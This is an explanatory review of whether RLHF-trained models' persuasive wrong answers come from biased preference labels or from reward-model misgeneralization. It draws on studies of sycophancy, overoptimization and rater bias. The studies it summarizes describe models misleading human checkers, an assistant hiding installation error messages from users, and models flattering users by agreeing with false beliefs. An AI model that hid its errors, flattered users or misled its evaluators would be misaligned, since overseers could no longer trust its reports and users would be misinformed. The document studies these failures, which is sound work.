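# Why models trained on human feedback give persuasive wrong answers: biased preference labels or reward-model misgeneralization

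## The question and the two candidate sources

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they chose. RLHF became the standard last stage in preparing a chatbot for release, and it generally makes models more useful. However, models trained this way are known to sometimes give convincing wrong answers.

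*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a wrong answer that became more persuasive after RLHF. The model was asked whether the Belphins, who govern the Earth in a story, were robots or an alien race. The correct answer is robots, but the RLHF-trained model chose the alien race and defended its choice with passages quoted from the story. A checker who had the story and three minutes to decide approved the answer because it "provides the evidence needed and thus the answer is correct". Before RLHF, the same model had also chosen the alien race, but had supported it with a quotation that another checker found irrelevant.

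There are two candidate explanations for persuasive wrong answers. The people whose comparisons trained the model may have preferred such answers, in which case training reproduced their preference. Or the reward model, a second model that learns to predict people's choices and then stands in for them during training, may have given high scores to answers that nobody had judged or that people would have rejected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists both labeler biases and reward-model errors among the things that RLHF can amplify. They are different faults, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the training works.

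### How RLHF works

A developer takes a language model that can already predict text and fine-tunes it on answers written by people to produce the base policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the action is the answer to a prompt, so the policy is the language model being trained.

The developer then collects comparisons. A rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user, sees two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the best. Developers ask for comparisons because people struggle to score single answers consistently, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on the method, notes. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbot answers. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One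 model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater chose the second answer. The record of such a choice, called a preference label, shows which answer won but not why. The winning answer here was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, so the label doesn't show which of these qualities the rater preferred.

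Next the developer trains the reward model on these labels. The usual design takes a language model, removes its final layer and puts in its place one that outputs a single number r for each answer. Training fits these numbers to the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(rater chooses A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The predicted chance that A wins is 50% if the two answers have equal scores, about 73% if A leads by one point, and about 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so comparisons cannot determine the scores themselves, as Liu and colleagues point out. Adding ten points to every score, for example, would not change the predictions.

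Finally the developer trains the policy. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nearly all such training includes a charge for moving away from the base policy. In the version that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used to train models to summarize Reddit posts, the policy receives

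r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

for answer y to prompt x, where π is the policy being trained, π₀ the base policy and β a constant that the developer sets. If the new policy is ten times as likely as the old one to produce some answer, the charge for that answer is about 2.3β. Averaged over answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies, hence the name KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for it: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps the policy's answers close to those that the reward model saw in its own training. A lower β means more optimization pressure, that is, a harder push towards high scores. A simpler way to apply such pressure is best-of-N, which leaves the policy alone, samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

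Raters see very few of the answers produced in this last stage. In the 2019 paper, the policy produced two million answers during training, while the largest set of labels held 60,000 comparisons, each among four answers. The reward model alone scored nearly all of the policy's answers. Developers can collect new labels partway through and retrain the reward model on the current policy's answers, which was done nineteen times in the paper's runs with continuous labelling. Even then, most answers used to train the policy have only a predicted human judgment.

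### Three rewards and two gaps

It helps to separate three scores that an answer could receive, following a notation that Wen and colleagues introduced.

The true reward, R*, is what the developer wants. For the present subject that is mainly correctness.

The rater reward, R_human, is the score that the rater population would give an answer under the rating conditions in use, including the time limit, the instructions and any reference material. It is partly hypothetical because it is defined even for answers that no rater ever saw. Unlike R*, it depends on the rating conditions, so it may change a great deal if raters get ten more minutes per answer.

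The learned reward, R_train, is the score that drives the training, usually the reward model's output.

The error in the learned reward then splits in two:

R_train − R* = (R_train − R_human) + (R_human − R*)

This identity holds for any answer and shows where an error enters. The gap R_train − R_human is the reward model's error. It is usually small on answers like those in the labels but can be large elsewhere, so it is usually called reward-model misgeneralization. The gap R_human − R* is rater error. When it gets into the labels, it biases them, so that they systematically favour some feature, such as confidence or agreement, over correctness. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so researchers cannot literally subtract a rater's score from its output. Instead, they look at differences between answers to the same prompt, which split into the same two parts.

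Some wrong answers come from neither gap. A model may lack the knowledge it needs, and the Belphins model was wrong both before and after RLHF. The identity describes what the reward adds to these errors.

Work on summaries gives a fairly clear example of each gap. In the 2019 paper, raters from a labelling company compared human-written summaries of Reddit posts with a simple baseline, the first three sentences of the post. They chose the copied sentences 97% of the time. The models trained on such raters' labels became, in the paper's words, "smart copiers". Stiennon and colleagues later wrote that the raters considered these models' summaries good, while the researchers considered them fairly poor. The reward model had learned the raters' preferences, but those preferences differed from those of the researchers who hired them.

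Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained and monitored their raters closely, until raters agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another. They then found the other gap, between the reward model's predictions and the raters' actual preferences, by training a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and having raters judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under stronger optimization, the predicted and actual preferences diverged, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' choices. The most heavily optimized policy summarized a post about a broken fridge with the words "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", followed by a plea for help. This stage, where the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward it approximates falls, is called overoptimization.

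*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the cause as a shift in the data during training, as the policy's answers stop resembling those the reward model learned from. Accurate labels do not prevent this. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) stresses that many different scoring rules can fit the same labels. In the South African example, a reward model could predict the rater's choice by scoring correctness, length or caution, because that one label fits all three.

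### An invented example with three answers

The two gaps can act together, and repairing only one may then have an unwelcome effect. Suppose a policy can give three answers to a question: one that is correct but hedged, one that is wrong and confident, and one that is wrong and padded with headings, lists and irrelevant detail. The labels included no answer like the third. The numbers below are made up, and all three rewards are on one scale for convenience.

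| Answer | R* | R_human | R_train | R_train − R_human | R_human − R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, hedged | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Wrong, confident | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong, padded | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.7 | +0.2 |

Training pushes the policy towards the padded answer, which has the highest learned reward. Raters would reject that answer, and so would a developer who read a few samples, so the developer would naturally try to improve the reward model. Suppose this succeeds completely, so that R_train equals R_human for every answer. The scores become 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, and the policy moves to the confident wrong answer. Fixing only the reward model has made the policy's answer more persuasive, raising the raters' score for it from 0.2 to 0.7, but no more correct.

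Correcting the raters' judgments alone would have worked in this example. If they judged perfectly, and the reward model learned their new scores for the first two answers but still gave the padded one 0.9, the correct answer would win with a score of 1. But a reward model's scores have no ceiling, and a padded answer that scored 1.1 would beat the correct one however good the raters were. Small differences like these matter more as optimization pressure grows. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's belief even when it is false.

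### Why approval does not settle the source

If people reject the trained model's wrong answers in the example, we can reasonably blame the reward model, since their rejection shows that R_train has diverged from R_human. However, their approval would not show that the labels are to blame.

A reward model can generalize in a way that exploits a weakness in the raters, even if no label reflects that weakness. Suppose the labels cover only easy questions, which raters always judge correctly, and that correct answers to these questions usually sound confident. Casper and colleagues describe how a reward model can learn from such a correlation that confidence is good, and how training then makes the policy more confident. On hard questions, the policy now gives confident wrong answers, and raters who cannot check them approve them. This happens even though every label was accurate and no rater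 chose a confident answer over a correct one when labeling.

How often this happens is an empirical question. Wen and colleagues argue that it is harder for a policy to mislead people than to mislead a reward model, because the policy receives only R_train, never R_human, so whatever it learns from the first must carry over to the second. This is easiest when the labels already contain the weakness. Biased labels are therefore the more likely source when raters approve a wrong answer, but this argument doesn't prove that they are the source in any given case.

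There are therefore two separate questions: do the labels favour the feature over correctness, and do fresh raters approve the optimized answer? Fresh raters are people who judge the trained policy's answers and whose judgments were not used to train it. The answers to these questions give four cases. The table uses them to sort the evidence and does not come from any of the works cited.

| | Fresh raters approve the optimized answer | Fresh raters reject the optimized answer |
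|---|---|---|
| **Labels favour the feature over correctness** | Biased labels, which the reward model learned faithfully | Biased labels, which the reward model exaggerated beyond the raters' own taste |
| **Labels do not favour the feature over correctness** | Misgeneralization into a weakness of the raters that no label covered | Misgeneralization that the raters can see |

The copied summaries of 2019 belong at the top left, if copying counts as the feature and the researchers' idea of a good summary as the standard. The fridge summary belongs at the bottom right. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) points to the top right. It reports that features such as length and jargon were unevenly spread between the answers people had chosen and those they had rejected, which gave reward models a pattern to learn. In test answers that isolated these features, reward models and other automated judges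 contradicted the majority of human judges in 39.4% of evaluations. The match with the cell is only partial because these were test answers, not the output of a trained policy.

An answer in the right-hand column is wrong but not persuasive, at least to people like the raters, though it might still convince a user who reads faster or knows less. Persuasive wrong answers in the ordinary sense belong in the left-hand column, where the dispute is between the two rows. The Belphins answer belongs in that column because a person who had no part in the training approved it, but that approval doesn't show which row it belongs in. To determine the row, one would have to examine the labels for pairs of equally correct answers, or for pairs in which the confident answer is the wrong one. Showing that confident answers won more often overall wouldn't be enough, because they may also have been correct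 more often.

Fresh raters measure R_human, not correctness, and only if they work under the same conditions as the original raters. The 2019 paper calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people that trained it. Success in such an evaluation shows that the model fits the human reward, but not whether that reward captures what the developers care about. To find the gap between R_human and R*, an experimenter also needs an answer key that does not come from the raters.

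### Liking a feature and failing to notice a mistake

Raters make two kinds of error. A rater may like a feature for its own sake. For example, someone who holds a false belief may keep choosing the answer that agrees with it, even after seeing the evidence. Or a rater may want the correct answer but fail to notice that the one they are judging is wrong. In their survey, Casper and colleagues similarly distinguish evaluators who pursue the wrong goals from those who lack the time, information or ability to judge well.

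Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, formally model how raters fail to notice errors. In their model, the rater sees only part of what an assistant does, forms a belief about the rest, and scores the whole run by the return (the total reward) expected under that belief, G_obs. If the actual return is G, the run's overestimation error is max(0, G_obs − G), which is the positive part of R_human − R*. They show that if a given run always looks the same to the rater, then even with unlimited comparisons, the optimal policy under RLHF is the one that maximizes the average of G_obs, which measures how good its behaviour looks to the rater.

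Their example is an assistant that installs graphics drivers on a user's computer. When an installation fails, the assistant can either leave the error message in the log or redirect it where the user will not see it. Without the message, the user cannot tell a failed installation from a system that the assistant left untouched. If the user interprets the missing message optimistically, they prefer the run with the hidden error, and training rewards hiding errors. In this setup, the raters have exactly the right values and the reward model has unlimited data, so the entire error comes from what the raters cannot see. If they saw everything, the same comparisons would be enough to recover the true return up to a constant, and therefore the best policy.

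Lack of information is only one reason evaluators fail to notice wrong answers. Casper and colleagues consider mistakes from haste or inattention tractable within RLHF, but they consider the difficulty of judging hard tasks fundamental, because people can judge such tasks badly even with full information and plenty of time.

The two kinds of rater error look identical in the labels, since the wrong answer wins either way. One could separate them by pointing out the mistake and asking the rater to judge again. A rater who had missed the mistake should switch, while one who liked the feature should not. The Belphins checker seems to have missed the mistake, because the checker earned $3 for a right judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, and gave the evidence as the reason for approving. But a rater with three minutes and a long story may come to treat a neat quotation or a confident tone as a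 sign of correctness. After enough of these judgments, it becomes hard to tell whether the rater is using the feature as a clue or has come to like it for its own sake.

The right remedy for an error depends on its source. Keeping the policy close to the answers that raters judged, or correcting the reward model's scores, reduces R_train − R_human. At best, this produces a policy whose answers the raters would approve. Better rating reduces R_human − R*. Changing the instructions or the raters may help when raters like the wrong feature, and giving raters more time or help with checking may help when they miss mistakes. Neither approach corrects the reward model's scores for answers unlike any that raters see.

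## Studies of what raters prefer

Researchers can look for rater error without training a model. Some analyse preference labels developers have already collected. Others show people answers with known flaws and record which answers they choose or which flaws they report. Both groups compare R_human, the raters' own reward, with a separate standard of correctness. Most of these studies find that raters penalise mistakes less than a developer would want. It is harder to tell whether the raters missed the mistake or liked something else about the answer.

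### Mistakes that raters overlook

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, studied what influences a single quality score. They used 900 texts, mostly written by language models, that summarized news articles, described products or explained how to do something. One group of crowd-workers scored each text from 1 to 5 by the criteria they thought important. A second group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, and inconsistency with information in the request.

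The researchers then fitted a lasso regression, which predicts the score from the errors and drops errors that add little to the prediction. An error's weight is the number of points the score is predicted to fall when that error is present. Refusal had the largest weight, and factual mistakes and inconsistency had much smaller ones, so a text that declined to help typically lost more points than a text that helped with false information. Four kinds of error had no weight, but they occurred in under 1% of the texts, too few to show whether raters mind them.

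The low weight of factual mistakes could mean that the people giving scores did not mind them much, or that they did not know about them. They were only asked to imagine how happy they would be with the text as a user, while the second group was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The second group's marks are also an unreliable measure of factual accuracy. When Hosking and colleagues included texts written for a different prompt, crowd-workers marked them as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgment of the facts.

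A second experiment gives clearer evidence that raters overlook mistakes. The researchers used hidden instructions to vary the style of the models' answers. One asked for a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" answer, another for an authoritative, assertive and persuasive one, a third for simple words, as if for a child, and a fourth for long words and technical terms. Crowd-workers marked errors in 1,500 answers without seeing these instructions. The researchers marked a sample of 300 themselves to estimate how many errors there really were. The table shows how often each group found a factual mistake, excluding refusals.

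| Instruction to the model | Crowd-workers found a factual mistake | Researchers found a factual mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd-workers reported less than a third as many factual mistakes in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, although the researchers counted about twice as many. The rate of mistakes that crowd-workers reported was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but less than a tenth of it for assertive answers. Inconsistency followed the same pattern. Complex language had no significant effect on how many factual mistakes the crowd-workers reported.

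Finding errors was these crowd-workers' whole task, so they missed the errors rather than ignored them. Tone may not be the only reason, because the cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which would make them easier to check. The researchers also concede that their own marks are not strictly unbiased.

The evidence that raters liked assertiveness for its own sake is weaker. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues note that good answers may simply sound more assertive. The cautious instruction produced the worst-rated answers, but those answers were also short, which may have lowered their ratings, since raters in the first experiment preferred longer texts up to the point where they became repetitive.

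### Hedged answers and confident ones

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, conclude from four public datasets of preference labels that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty. They had expected raters to prefer strengtheners, which are phrases such as "I'm certain", but these appeared in a slightly smaller share of chosen texts (2.72%) than of rejected ones (2.95%). In direct comparisons, raters chose plain statements over strengthened ones 9% more often. Hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe" did worse. They appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, and lost to both plain and strengthened statements.

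This apparent bias may partly be a preference for correct answers. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions, Zhou and colleagues found that language models were right in 53% of answers with strengtheners and 32% of answers with hedges. If the preference data followed a similar pattern, raters who cared only about correctness would also have rejected hedged answers more often.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a trivia game whose results suggest that people treat wording as a clue to correctness. An AI agent called Marvin began to answer a question about an obscure capital city, and the player decided whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up. When Marvin hedged, players looked the answer up about 90% of the time. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when it used a strengthener, and about as often when it made a plain statement, so an answer can seem confident simply because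 it contains no hedge.

In later versions of the game, players gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. When Marvin's wording matched his accuracy, players learned to use it almost perfectly. In another version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and players relied on such answers 73% of the time. They had no reason to like confidence for its own sake, because relying on a wrong answer lost them a point. They missed the errors because they could not check the capital and trusted the wording instead.

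A reward model trained on the four datasets had a much stronger preference for plain statements than the labels suggest. It gave plain phrases an average score of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 3.2 points implies that a plain statement would be preferred to a strengthened one about 96% of the time. But the test used only opening phrases such as "I think it's", with no answer after them. The labelled texts differed in many other ways, which could hide the effect of a phrase. *One Bias After Another* (2026) later tested complete answers and found that reward models prefer direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones.

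### Answers that agree with the user

The main study of agreement is by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public dataset of preference labels from the AI company Anthropic, and used only the part where raters judged helpfulness. For each pair, they asked GPT-4 which answer had more of each of 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness, assertiveness, and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices:

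P(rater chooses A over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal, and α is the feature's weight. If A has more of a feature with a weight of 0.24 and the answers are otherwise equal, A has a 56% chance of being preferred. The largest effects were about this size. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on held-out pairs, while a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%.

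Agreement with the user was one of the strongest predictors of the raters' choices, though assertiveness was a stronger predictor in some robustness checks. Raters also favored more truthful answers. The labels therefore reward both agreement and truthfulness, so an answer that sacrifices truth to agree with the user is rewarded for the agreement but penalized for being less truthful.

Because the regression holds truthfulness fixed, it comes close to comparing equally correct answers, and its result suggests that raters liked agreement. But GPT-4 judged truthfulness without an answer key. If a user was right and GPT-4 failed to notice that the agreeing answer was more accurate, a rater's preference for accuracy would look like a preference for agreement. The agreement feature also doesn't separate users' beliefs from their preferences. Someone who asks for dinner ideas and mentions that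 they don't eat meat should get a vegetarian recipe, and a rater who picks that answer is not rewarding sycophancy.

Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which agreeing with the user was always wrong. They assembled 266 misconceptions, ranging from "climate change is a hoax" to "the sun is yellow when viewed from space", and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty according to how likely Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2 was to call each one true. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment. A language model then wrote a correction with an explanation and, when instructed to deceive subtly, a paragraph defending the misconception. The researchers sampled 4,096 versions of the deceptive paragraph and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

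Five crowd-workers compared each pair, with instructions not to consult outside sources. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. When they chose the false answer, they probably missed the error. The false belief belonged to an imaginary user, so they had little reason to enjoy hearing it confirmed. The effect of difficulty also supports this explanation, since a taste for agreement should not depend much on how obscure the misconception is. The raters saw the most appealing of thousands of attempts to deceive them, so the result shows that such answers can fool raters who don't check facts, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary labelling.

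On the same misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model usually scored the explained correction above the deceptive answer, but at the hardest level it favoured the deceptive answer 45% of the time. It scored the deceptive answer above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", in 95% of cases. The crowd-workers never judged the bare corrections, so this figure cannot be traced to their preferences. The reward model may also have penalized bare corrections for not being very helpful.

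Later work supports the view that readers miss errors when the writing is persuasive or the correction is unclear. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated the plausibility of answers to commonsense questions, and arguments written by a language model for or against an answer changed their ratings. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), readers of English, German and Chinese saw language models respond to false statements. Some responses corrected the statement only indirectly, or mixed the correction with affirmation. Most forms of correction did not reliably show readers that the statement was inaccurate. Neither study measured preferences, but a rater is unlikely to reward a correction they do not notice.

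The best evidence that people like agreement comes from studies of personal advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In the first, participants read about a conflict posted to a Reddit forum, where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read an AI response that either affirmed the poster's actions or sided with the community. In the second, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a model that was either sycophantic or not. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

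These participants seem to have liked being told that they were right, but they also came to believe it. On a seven-point scale, those who received sycophantic responses rated themselves about two points more in the right in the first experiment and one point more in the second. A participant who now believes that they behaved well will naturally consider a response that says so accurate, so it is hard to separate participants' liking for agreement from their failure to notice an error. In the second experiment, participants discussed their own conflicts, which nobody outside the conversation had judged, so there may not always have been an error to notice.

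Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the work in *Science* under the same title, covering three experiments and 2,405 participants. Neither version tests whether people prefer agreement on factual questions, where a user could look up the answer. Participants also rated only the response they received instead of choosing between two, so their ratings are more like the feedback a user might give in a live product than a paid annotator's preference label.

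### The rater's state during the work

A preference label may also depend on how the rater was feeling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long or distressing annotation work gradually changes what raters notice, tolerate and reward. They give each answer a score that depends on the rater's state s, so that

P(rater in state s chooses A over B) = σ(r(A|s) − r(B|s)).

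The reward model learns from the average of these probabilities over all the states raters were in. If the states vary at random around a stable preference, their effects mostly cancel out as labels accumulate, but not if working conditions keep pushing raters in one direction. Suppose rested raters choose a soothing answer over an accurate one 50% of the time, exhausted raters do so 60% of the time, and exhausted raters supply half of the labels. The reward model would learn a rate of 55%, and collecting more labels under the same conditions would only make that estimate more precise.

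The argument also implies that agreement between raters is poor evidence of good labels, because raters who work under the same conditions may be biased in the same direction. Discarding labels on which raters disagree would not remove this bias.

This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk define their terms, make five testable predictions and plan a pilot study, but they report no measurements of raters. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain concerns content moderation and safety labelling, with less on people who compare chatbot answers. They suggest that strain could carry over if the same workers do both jobs. The proposal also doesn't settle which kind of rater error strain would cause. Tired raters might miss more mistakes, while distressed ones might come to prefer answers that offer comfort.

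### From biased labels to a trained model

Even a clear bias in the labels would not show that the bias explains a trained model's behaviour. The reward model would first have to learn the bias, which is plausible, since Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, found that standard reward models largely reproduced the bias in a set of gender-biased preference labels. The bias would then have to change the policy, and the results of Sharma and colleagues on this are mixed.

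"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" first examined sycophancy in five chatbots that companies had trained with human feedback. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27% (in Llama 2). If the preference labels were the main cause of this behaviour, optimizing harder against a reward model trained on them should generally increase it.

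Sharma and colleagues tested this with the reward model for Claude 2, which had learned partly from the hh-rlhf labels and partly from AI judgments of harmfulness. They measured three kinds of sycophancy:

- in feedback, where the model praises an argument more if the user says they like it;
- in answers, where the model adopts the user's suggestion;
- in mimicry, where the model repeats the user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

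With best-of-N sampling from a version of Claude 1.3, raising N to 32 reduced mimicry and sycophancy in answers. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same reward model, mimicry and sycophancy in feedback rose. In another training run with a different reward model, sycophancy in feedback and answers rose, while mimicry showed no clear trend. The researchers suggest that agreement is only one of several features that raise these reward models' scores, and that the outcome also depends on the optimization method.

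The policy was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues infer that earlier stages, including pretraining and fine-tuning on written examples, probably contributed. They add that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it during training, but it remained. The labels may therefore help explain why sycophancy persisted, even if it began earlier.

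To estimate how much a better reward model would help, the researchers returned to the 266 misconceptions. They instructed a model to give sycophantic answers, sampled 4,096 answers for each misconception, and let different reward models pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer picked by Claude 2's reward model was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. With an "oracle" that picked a truthful answer whenever there was one, the figure was about 25%, because in those cases the policy had produced no truthful answer. The 50-point difference comes from the reward model's scores, but it combines both gaps, R_train − R_human and R_human − R*. Separating them would require knowing which of the 4,096 answers the crowd-workers would have picked, and they compared only two.

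The reward model also did better when Sharma and colleagues put a request for factual accuracy before the conversation. This suggests that it could recognize truthful answers to some extent but gave truthfulness too little weight without the request. Either labels that favour agreement or poor generalization from accurate labels could cause this.

Comparisons between finished models also cannot isolate the effect of biased labels. Zhou and colleagues found that earlier versions of GPT-3 used more hedges than strengtheners, while the version trained with RLHF did the reverse, as one would expect if raters dislike hedging. However, the labels they analysed were used to train a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, while OpenAI used its own reward models. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than models from the company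 Cohere that received the same quality scores. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways too. To attribute a model's wrong answers to biased labels, an experimenter would have to change only the labels and see whether the wrong answers change.

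## Comparisons of reward models with raters on the same answers

Studies of raters measure the gap between R_human and correctness. To measure the gap between a reward model's scores and the raters' preferences, researchers have to collect both for the same answers. The answers being compared should also differ in only one feature, so that researchers can attribute a disagreement to that feature.

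The usual method is to rewrite an answer y into a version y′ that has more of one feature, and then check which version the reward model and the raters prefer. The reward model prefers y′ if r(y′) > r(y), and the raters prefer it if most of them vote for it. If reward models often choose y′ where raters choose y, the feature raises R_train more than R_human. This comparison doesn't use an answer key, so it can't show whether the raters are right.

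### Five features, changed one at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues applied this method in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* to length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, by which they mean making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. In their example of jargon, a plain statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure becomes "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

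A language model asked to add jargon to an answer may also make other changes, such as fixing a clumsy sentence. Comparing the original answer with the rewrite would measure the effect of these changes along with that of the jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first to add a feature such as jargon and then to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. Many of the side effects should cancel out because both versions are rewrites by GPT-4o. The procedure comes from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024).

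The double rewrite doesn't isolate a feature perfectly. In the published example of vagueness, the vague answer has labels such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications", while the specific answer is ordinary prose. GPT-4o seems to have added structure along with vagueness.

For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The questions about structure, jargon and length came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness questions were about research on language processing. The researchers then scored the same pairs with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters and calculated two measures:

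- skew, the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers y′;
- miscalibration, the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority prefer different versions.

Raters also have a skew, which can equal the reward model's even when miscalibration is high. If the raters and the reward model each choose the jargon version in half of the pairs, their skews are equal, but they disagree on every pair if those halves don't overlap.

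The reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time on average, but the rate was over 50% for vagueness and jargon and about 15% for structure. Reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, and raters chose it about as often. Reward models scored the jargon version higher in 47.5% of pairs, while raters chose it in 20.9%. For length, the figures were 60.1% and 33.7%. Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices. The average correlation was −0.12 for raters, who tended slightly to avoid these features, and +0.36 for reward models, which tended to favor them.

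Overall, the reward models favored sycophancy almost as often as the raters, who chose the more agreeable version about half the time. But they disagreed with the raters on 40.6% of individual pairs. Given the raters' even split, a reward model choosing at random would have disagreed on 50%. Only 85 of the pairs had a clear majority, so 40.6% is not reliably better than chance.

The raters hardly agreed with one another either. Bharadwaj and colleagues count a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. On this scale, three people flipping coins would average 75%, or a little less if they sometimes called a tie. The raters who judged sycophancy averaged 74.1%. Overall, the reward models therefore favored answers that agreed with the user no more than these raters did, but the raters shared little judgment about particular answers for the models to match.

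By contrast, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time when they judged the pairs directly. A developer who replaced raters with language models like these might therefore introduce a bias that these raters didn't have.

### Who made the labels and who judged the pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs to find out where the reward models' preferences came from. When only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. They describe these as human choices and suggest that reward models turn slight patterns in human labels into much stronger preferences.

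However, most of the labels did not come from people. All four reward models learned from a dataset that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled from public sources for *Skywork-Reward*. ArmoRM, another reward model, labelled 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs in the original version, or 73%, and GPT-4 labelled another 8,504. The version used here omits about 5,000 of the ArmoRM pairs, which hardly changes the proportions.

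The dataset lists humans as the source of the remaining 13,930 labels, but 6,709 of these don't record a person's preference. The original labels showed whether a request was harmful and whether an answer refused it. Liu and colleagues converted them into preferences by counting a refusal as the better answer if the request was harmful and the worse one if it was harmless. Only the other 7,221 pairs, about 9% of the total, rest on people's ratings of how helpful the answers were.

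The gap between a reward model and raters therefore has two parts. If R_label is the score that the source of the labels would give, then

R_train − R_human = (R_train − R_label) + (R_label − R_human).

The 39.4% figure combines two parts, and only the first is an error in learning from the labels. The second arises because ArmoRM, GPT-4 and a rule about refusals do not match the raters' preferences.

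The answer with more jargon won 54.4% of the time in the training labels, 47.5% with the reward models and 20.9% with the new raters. By this measure, the reward models did not exaggerate the preference for jargon in their labels; the large difference is between the labels and the new raters. The comparison is rough, because the training pairs also differed in other ways, and about half of the pairs that ArmoRM labelled were about mathematics, where technical terms are often appropriate. Still, the reward models may have learned from their labels a preference that the new raters did not share.

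The figures for structure also don't show that reward models exaggerated raters' preferences. The preference for structure was 65.5% in the labels and 89.5% in the reward models, but the new raters showed the same strong preference as the reward models. Even a slight liking for lists can decide nearly every comparison when the two answers are otherwise equal.

The choice of new raters also affects the result. For four of the features, Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person judged at most three pairs per study and had to justify each choice in writing. An annotator who labels hundreds of pairs a day may judge them less carefully.

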